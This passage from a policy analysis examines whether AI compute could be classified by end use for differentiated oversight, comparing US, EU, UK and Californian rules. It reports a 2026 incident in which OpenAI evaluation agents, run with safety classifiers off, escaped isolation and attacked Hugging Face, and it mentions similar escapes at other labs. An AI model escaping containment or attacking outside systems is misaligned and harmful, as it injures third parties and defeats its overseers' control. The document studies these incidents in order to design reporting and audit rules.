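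Some chip exports still need approval in advance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless only preapproved organisations take part in the transaction. Exporters also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports.

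Those reports must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They would be an excellent source for a register of who holds which chips, but less useful for classifying compute by purpose, because the required fields don't include what the end users compute.

### Doubts about authority and enforcement

The November rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule could cite that support and the agency's earlier advice. The government could answer that it is regulating what happens to exported chips, which it already has authority to do, and not computing services as such.

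By early December the rule was two weeks old, and no enforcement case appeared to be public. BIS has threatened to blacklist foreign companies that help others evade the rule and to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Some governments may collect their own information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use.

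### The EU AI Act follows the system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models, not chips. It excludes systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover a contractor's targeting software, provided the software has no other use.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems only where they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells one system to both an army and a police force, the Act applies to it. According to the Act's preamble, even temporary civilian use of a military system comes under the rules, such as when an army lends its surveillance software to the police for a single event. An army can, however, use a civilian system for defence without bringing that use under the Act.

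How strictly the EU AI Act regulates a civilian system depends on the system's task. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, border control, policing and essential services. The list includes software that assesses whether a person deserves a loan but excludes software that detects financial fraud. A bank could run both on the same chips in the same hour, alongside coding tools that are also not high-risk. All three would count as "enterprise" use, but the Act separates them by their effect on people outside the bank.

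The company that provides the system states the system's intended purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. For most listed uses, the company also assesses for itself whether the system meets the requirements. Authorities can demand the documents and investigate, but an outside body does not usually check the declared purpose before the system goes on sale.

The Act also assigns responsibility when a system's purpose changes. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The chatbot's original maker does not have to predict every use, and nobody has to monitor the chips. But the authorities may not learn of the change unless the company reports it or an applicant complains. The high-risk duties also start later than most of the others, so there is little evidence of how well they work in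 practice.

By contrast, the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the developer regardless of how customers later use the model, which avoids dividing one training run among students, banks and ministries.

### A British line between private and shared data centres

As introduced in November 2025, the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place security duties on most data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW. The threshold is 10 MW for an "enterprise" data centre, which an organisation runs solely for its own computing.

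Those thresholds correspond to about 690 and 6,900 H100s. A bank with 3,000 H100s in its own building would be below the higher threshold. If it started renting some of them to other companies, the lower threshold would apply and the building would come under the bill, even if the bank added no chips and its own use didn't change.

The difference is reasonable for a law about security, since a failure at a shared site can harm many organisations at once. But the law uses "enterprise" differently from a classification by end use. The term would cover a data centre that a social network owns and uses to entertain the public, but not a shared site full of bank software. An operator can tell from its own contracts whether its site counts as enterprise, without asking what its customers are computing.

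### Checking once or throughout a chip's life

The table starts with a cluster of 1,000 H200s, which needs about 1.45 MW, and changes one thing at a time. Each column covers one law and assumes that the cluster falls within its scope.

| Change at the cluster | US tariff | US remote-access rule | EU AI Act | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner starts renting it to a local hospital | None stated | No effect | No effect by itself | Duties begin |
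| A Chinese-owned company replaces the hospital as tenant | None stated | Authorisation needed | No effect by itself | No effect |
| A tenant's chatbot starts assessing loan applicants | None stated | No effect | High-risk duties begin | No effect |
| A tenant replaces its chatbot with a system used only to plan weapons strikes | None stated | No effect, unless the work is for a restricted company | The new system is outside the Act | No effect |

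A single check at the border is cheap to run, and the importer knows at once what it owes. It works best when the fact being checked cannot change without anyone noticing. Sending a chip on to China, for example, requires an export licence, so a second check follows automatically. But a chip may switch from serving consumers to serving an army without being moved, and the declaration made at import would then be out of date.

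Later checks catch more of these changes but need someone to report them. The November rule makes reporting manageable by relying on who owns the customer and how much capacity it rents, which a data centre can find in company registers and contracts. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the rule depends on both where the hardware goes and how computing becomes available after shipment. Apart from the recommender exemption, though, the rule depends on who the customer is throughout the chip's life, not on what the customer uses the computing for.

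The EU AI Act classifies software by its purpose, but it would not show which chips a loan-scoring system used or for how many hours. None of these laws would produce a running count of compute by end use, even if everyone complied fully.

The rules on later changes suggest a middle course between a single declaration and constant monitoring. Whoever changes the use must seek permission under the US rule, or take on new duties in Europe. A register of compute could work the same way, requiring a new declaration whenever a cluster got a new tenant or a tenant launched a different kind of service. An auditor could find a new tenant's contract, but if an existing tenant switched from tutoring students to training soldiers, the only trace might be in its own records.

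## Whether end-use categories could support different levels of oversight

Existing laws use the purpose of a chip or an AI system to decide specific questions, such as whether an importer must pay import duty or a lender must meet extra safety requirements. Differentiated oversight would go further by making the general strictness of AI rules depend on the computing's end-use category. For example, a regulator might apply stricter rules to a developer's research cluster than to a cluster that summarises hospital notes.

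### The case for treating markets differently

Gertz and Kilcrease make the best argument for setting different levels of oversight by end use, although they write about customers, not chips. They reason that buyers who would suffer from an unsafe product press the seller to make it safer, and that this pressure differs between markets.

Businesses tend to be cautious because they have regulators to satisfy and IT and cybersecurity departments that watch what new software does. Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments to be more cautious still, especially in military work, and more willing to consider catastrophes that would harm people other than the buyer. Consumers exert less pressure. They may worry about a breach that exposes their own messages but have little reason to ask whether a chatbot makes attacks on other people easier. Internal use has no outside buyer, so people outside the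 company may never learn what a model can do.

Each end-use category could carry different duties, aimed at the problems its market leaves unsolved. Business buyers want safe products but struggle to compare them, because developers write model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and risks) in different formats and mainly for technical readers. A standard disclosure would help these buyers. Consumers may need clearer rules on who pays when a product causes harm. Government customers need limits on what they can demand, since an agency can press a supplier to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The severe-risk disclosures that Gertz and Kilcrease propose for internal use would go confidentially to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates models.

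The argument is plausible but not well tested. It rests on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews, and the paper does not measure how much safety each kind of customer demands or gets. Businesses also care about safety mainly in their own work. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak account details, but it has little more reason than a student to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Gertz and Kilcrease accept that the benefits to national security would be imperfect.

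A second reason to use categories is to match oversight to risk. According to reports that Gertz and Kilcrease cite, safeguards take 5% to 16% of the compute that leading models use for inference. Meta's core business, which mostly runs recommender systems, had about 830,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If the same percentages applied there, checking every job for dangerous requests would take 42,000 to 133,000 H100e, even though a system that only ranks videos cannot answer such requests.

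Categories also help with emergency planning. The earlier hypothetical developer had 1,000 units of compute, of which 500 served R&D, 300 consumers, 180 enterprises and 20 government. If it lost 200 units, it could pause two-fifths of its R&D and keep all customer services running. If it lost 600, it would have to cut 100 units from customers even after stopping all R&D. A duty to keep essential services running would then need finer categories than "enterprise", to separate hospitals from games studios, for example.

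### Four objections

Companies can change how they use compute faster than a regulator can reclassify it. Colossus 1 went from running Grok to running Claude without changing owners, and Google reviews its compute allocation almost weekly. If regulatory duties depended on each cluster's main use, a company could move in and out of the stricter category several times a quarter.

This objection applies mostly to attaching duties to chips. A duty could attach to a service instead, so that anyone offering a chatbot to the public would have the same obligations wherever it ran. Where a rule has to apply to a data center, the stricter category could remain in force for a year after the qualifying use ends. Some companies would then carry duties longer than necessary, but they would gain nothing by moving computing jobs around at the end of a quarter.

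Danger may also depend more on what a model can do than on who uses it. A model that can break into computer networks is no safer when its user is an individual subscriber. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find security flaws, and gave access only to approved users for defensive work.

That example partly supports the objection, because the model's capability prompted the restriction, but the restriction worked by selecting customers. Customers can also change what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues describe how combining a model with a customer's classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware could give it abilities that its developer had no means of testing. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Military and intelligence users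 are among the few who hold such assets. It therefore seems reasonable to base the main duties on capability and add others where the use raises the risk.

Companies would also benefit from declaring the category with lighter oversight. If a developer spent $2 billion on inference in six months and safeguards cost 5% to 16% of that, it would spend $100 million to $320 million on safeguards. If it could avoid safeguards on a tenth of its inference by misdeclaring it, it would save $10 million to $32 million. California's frontier AI law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Unless a court counted many separate violations, the savings could exceed the penalty.

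Higher penalties would help deter false declarations, but the design of the categories matters more. If every developer has the same basic duties and a category can only add to them, a company gains much less from a false declaration. Regulators could also apply the strictest set of additional duties to any compute that a company leaves unexplained. Some boundaries would still be easy to exploit. For example, a company could describe a trial with its first paying customers as research.

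The last objection is that copying the EU AI Act's exemption for military and security systems would remove some of the highest-stakes uses from civilian scrutiny. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that a mistake in a military or police system can kill someone, and that powerful AI could let governments intrude much further into citizens' privacy.

Defenders of the exemption can answer that armed forces and intelligence services are overseen by others, such as inspectors, courts and legislative committees that can see secret material. A civilian AI regulator may have no staff with the necessary clearance. But these other overseers may not examine AI systems, so a legislature would have to check before relying on them.

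A narrower exemption could preserve more oversight by covering only the secret use. The developer would still report on the security and testing of the underlying model. The agency would also have to confirm in writing that the work served a military or intelligence mission, so a supplier could not exempt itself by writing "defence" on a form, and ordinary payroll work would stay under civilian rules.

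### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested these ideas. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had arisen from one of its own model evaluations. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work and placed the agents in an isolated environment, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model.

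This compute served no consumer, business or armed force. A scheme with only those three categories could not have classified it, so no duty would have applied to it. Dividing R&D compute among the categories of its later users would not have helped, because the evaluation would then have been split between consumer and enterprise use.

The amount of compute would not have drawn attention either. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack. Even if each of the 1,200 had fully occupied ten H100e, together they would have used 0.7% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, so an oversight scheme that ranked activities by share of compute would have put this one near the bottom.

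A fourth category for R&D and internal use would have covered the evaluation, but its effect would have depended on the duties attached to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation could continue.

If OpenAI had been required to report such warnings within 15 days, the period California allows for serious incidents, the deadline would have been 12 July. The outside investigators later examined events up to 13 July, so a report filed on that day would have arrived too late to prevent much. A requirement to pause the evaluation until a second team had reviewed the alert might have done more.

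The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment, according to KQED. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

### Why the reporting laws may not have applied

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and their laws define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has been harmed. The highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

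The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the July incident could meet each condition, but that it is far from clear it meets all of them. They find the risk condition the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A developer may also be unable to judge the risk until it investigates, although one purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

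California's legislators had deliberately narrowed the law, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July incident if it had become law. He has an interest in making that claim, which nobody can test. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but, since the attack, has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

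OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the EU's AI Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which probably means physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

The Act's reach over internal models is also uncertain, because its duties for general-purpose models apply to those placed on the EU market. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, finds the argument that internal deployment falls outside the Act unpersuasive, since developers usually build the model into a working system before using it. In this case, the duty to report is stronger than if only the unreleased model had been involved, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, was also involved.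 OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an earlier incident in May, in which its agents disrupted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.

### A rule that depends on shares

A legislature might try to cover R&D by imposing stricter duties on any company that uses more than half of the AI compute in its whole fleet for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's share of Google's running compute is between 32% and 67%, with a middle value of 46%. Because that range includes 50%, an outsider cannot tell whether the stricter duties would apply to Google. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on each side of the middle value, the chance that they would apply is a little under 40%.

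Google has better data, but it would still have to decide whether Gemini counts as frontier AI when it helps choose an advertisement. The outcome of the case could depend on that definition, and the regulator would have no independent figure to challenge Google's answer with.

The rule would give odd results even with perfect data. A company that used 1.8 million of its 3.4 million H100e for frontier AI would be above the line, at 53%. If it bought 300,000 more for advertising, its share would fall to 49% and the stricter duties would end, although its laboratory had lost no chips. If SpaceXAI used nearly all of its 615,000 H100e for frontier AI, it would face stricter duties than Google, whose laboratory probably has more than twice as much compute.

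An absolute threshold would work better. Applying the stricter duties from 500,000 H100e of frontier compute would have covered all five leading developers at the end of 2025, because even the lower ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals were above that level. The regulator would not need a precise figure for each developer's compute. It would have to raise the threshold as fleets grew, or the rule would soon cover much smaller developers too.

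### Other ways to decide who is covered

Laws already use several triggers that do not depend on end use. The table compares them with a three-way classification.

| Trigger | What a regulator has to establish | Main weakness | Would it have covered the July incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Ignores abilities gained when the model runs | Uncertain for the unreleased model |
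| Size of the developer | Revenue or total frontier compute | Leaves out capable small developers | Yes, if the duties included internal models |
| Capability tests | What the model can do | Tests can miss later improvements | Yes, but the test itself led to the attack |
| Particular applications | What a system is for | Leaves out work with no listed purpose | Probably not |
| Three end-use categories | Whom the computing serves | Leaves out R&D and internal use | No |

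Training compute is an attractive basis for oversight because a developer can calculate it and a cloud provider can check it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that the EU can classify a model as a systemic risk based on evaluations or a Commission decision, and that the EU AI Act also presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. He expects this threshold to matter more in practice than its status as a presumption suggests, because a regulator with few staff needs a clear cutoff.

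But a model can also become more capable by doing more computation when it answers. Ansari describes a capability that might need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that tries many times or reasons at greater length. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the smaller training run would occupy about 490 H100s for a month instead of 49,000, and would fall below the thresholds in both Europe and California.

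A compute threshold can leave out an important model. California's law, for example, covers incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI notes that public data does not confirm whether the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack exceeded that threshold.

Duties based on the developer's size avoid some of this difficulty. California adds heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a figure that a regulator can check in company accounts. Goemans and colleagues see value in regulating the organisation as a whole, because its incentives and decision-making shape how it handles every model. They also warn that such rules can favour established companies, become a formality and do little about open-weight models that anyone can run. A company that keeps a powerful model to itself may earn nothing from it directly,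 although its other income could still put it above the revenue threshold.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Their main weakness is that other people can improve a model after the developer has tested it, by giving it better tools, more time to reason or data the developer did not have. The Hugging Face incident exposed another difficulty, which is that developers test dangerous abilities on models with some safeguards turned off, so a law requiring more of these tests would also create more computing that needs close supervision.

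Rules for particular applications are already a form of end-use regulation, and they do not require counting chips. They suit harms that come from the task, such as an unfair loan decision, but are less useful for a general model whose risks go well beyond any one task. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that every company building on such a model could or should follow frontier safety practices, because most of their products add little to what the model can already do.

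Governments combine triggers for oversight. Caputo describes frontier rules, aimed at a few large companies, as a layer above ordinary rules for areas such as housing and consumer protection. End use seems best suited to a third layer, which would adjust duties for companies that the first two already cover.

### Baseline duties with additions for use

Under a mixed design, baseline requirements would apply to the developer and the facility. A developer above an absolute compute threshold would have to secure its models, keep records and report incidents, whether or not it had released the models. LawAI recommends a similar change in California, extending the duty to report to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training.

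Facilities would need their own baseline because the company that runs a facility may not control the models running in it. At Colossus 1, for example, SpaceX can protect the chips, but Anthropic is responsible for Claude. President Biden's AI order, since revoked, included a threshold for data centres of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit rating. A facility above a similar threshold could be required to identify its tenants and keep records of their capacity.

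Each end use would then add duties for the service concerned:

- **Consumer services:** clear information about risks and a way for users to report harm.
- **Enterprise services:** safety information in a standard format, plus plans to keep running where a hospital or power company depends on the service.
- **National security:** written confirmation of the purpose by the agency, with reports to an inspector who can see secret work.
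- **R&D and internal use:** a written plan before any test with safeguards turned off, a rule on who must stop it, and reports on near misses.

A developer that served all these markets would have all four sets of additional duties. No duty would depend on whether consumers accounted for 25% or 35% of its compute, so errors in the estimates would matter much less. The percentages would still help governments plan for shortages and decide where to send inspectors.

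The fourth category would probably cause the most disagreement. Developers discover what their models can do by testing them with safeguards turned off, and heavy paperwork might lead them to test less. Arnold and Llerena warn of this effect where a company has to report only the risk assessments it chooses to carry out. They recommend minimum requirements, so that skipping an assessment does not reduce a company's obligations. Tests with no realistic prospect of harm, such as checking a model's spelling, should not need a special plan.

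Civil government use would normally be subject to the same additional requirements as enterprise use, with further requirements where an agency uses AI to police people or decide on their benefits. Companies could have the same duties for recommender systems as for consumer uses, even if they reported the compute for those systems separately.

### Reports, recipients and auditors

Sending every report to one office would give too many people access to secret defence data and commercial plans. The table shows one way to divide the work.

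| Report | Timing | Recipient | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours by category, with R&D and internal use listed separately | Every quarter | AI regulator, which publishes rounded totals | Auditors who can see bills and job records |
| Risks from internal models | Every quarter | Technical body such as CAISI | Independent model evaluators |
| Incidents and near misses | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same technical body | Investigators who can demand records |
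| New tenant or new kind of service | Before it starts | AI regulator | Auditors who compare it with contracts |
| National security use | Every quarter, in secret | Inspector and legislative committee with clearance | The inspector, at the agency |

California already has some of these arrangements. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The same law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets the time limits for incidents in the table. In an emergency, though, the 24-hour report goes to an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police.

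The summaries may reveal little, because the law does not specify what an assessment must contain. LawAI proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports on each kind of catastrophic risk. It also wants incident reports to cover models escaping a developer's controls and autonomous cyberattacks, even when nobody is harmed. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

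The current recipients cannot always share what they learn. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The state will share the reports with the governor and legislature, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. LawAI finds no authority to share the internal-use summaries, so a warning about a model with military significance might stay in an emergency services office.

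Arnold and Llerena consider the federal government the natural recipient of information about national security, because states often lack the expertise. That would require a change in federal policy. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The EU could share some information with the United States under confidentiality agreements, but American officials would then depend on a foreign regulator for information about American companies.

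According to Mission Local, state lawmakers find it unclear whether AI companies are following California's law, so reports alone are probably not enough. The Hugging Face investigation shows that outsiders can do useful work inside a developer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved. Two of them worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed no information important to their conclusions.

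OpenAI agreed to that investigation after the attack became public. A permanent audit would need access that a company could not refuse, and the regulator should choose the auditor. LawAI recommends that California be able to demand records and testimony, use outside experts to examine the systems involved, and require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

Auditing the compute figures would take different skills. An auditor could compare a developer's report with its cloud providers' bills. If the providers billed 100 million chip-hours and the developer reported 97 million across its categories, the developer would have to explain the other 3 million, which might be idle time or unreported work. But if the developer reported 5 million hours of internal use as enterprise use, the total would stay the same, and the auditor could not detect the error from the bills or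 reliably detect it from chip readings.

To check how a developer classified its compute, a civilian auditor would have to take a random sample of jobs and trace each one to a customer account, a research project or an internal team. For defence work, the auditor could confirm only the capacity in the contract, and a separate inspector would have to check how the agency used it. Unless the auditor and the inspector compared their totals, a developer could report the same chips to the auditor as research and to the inspector as defence capacity.
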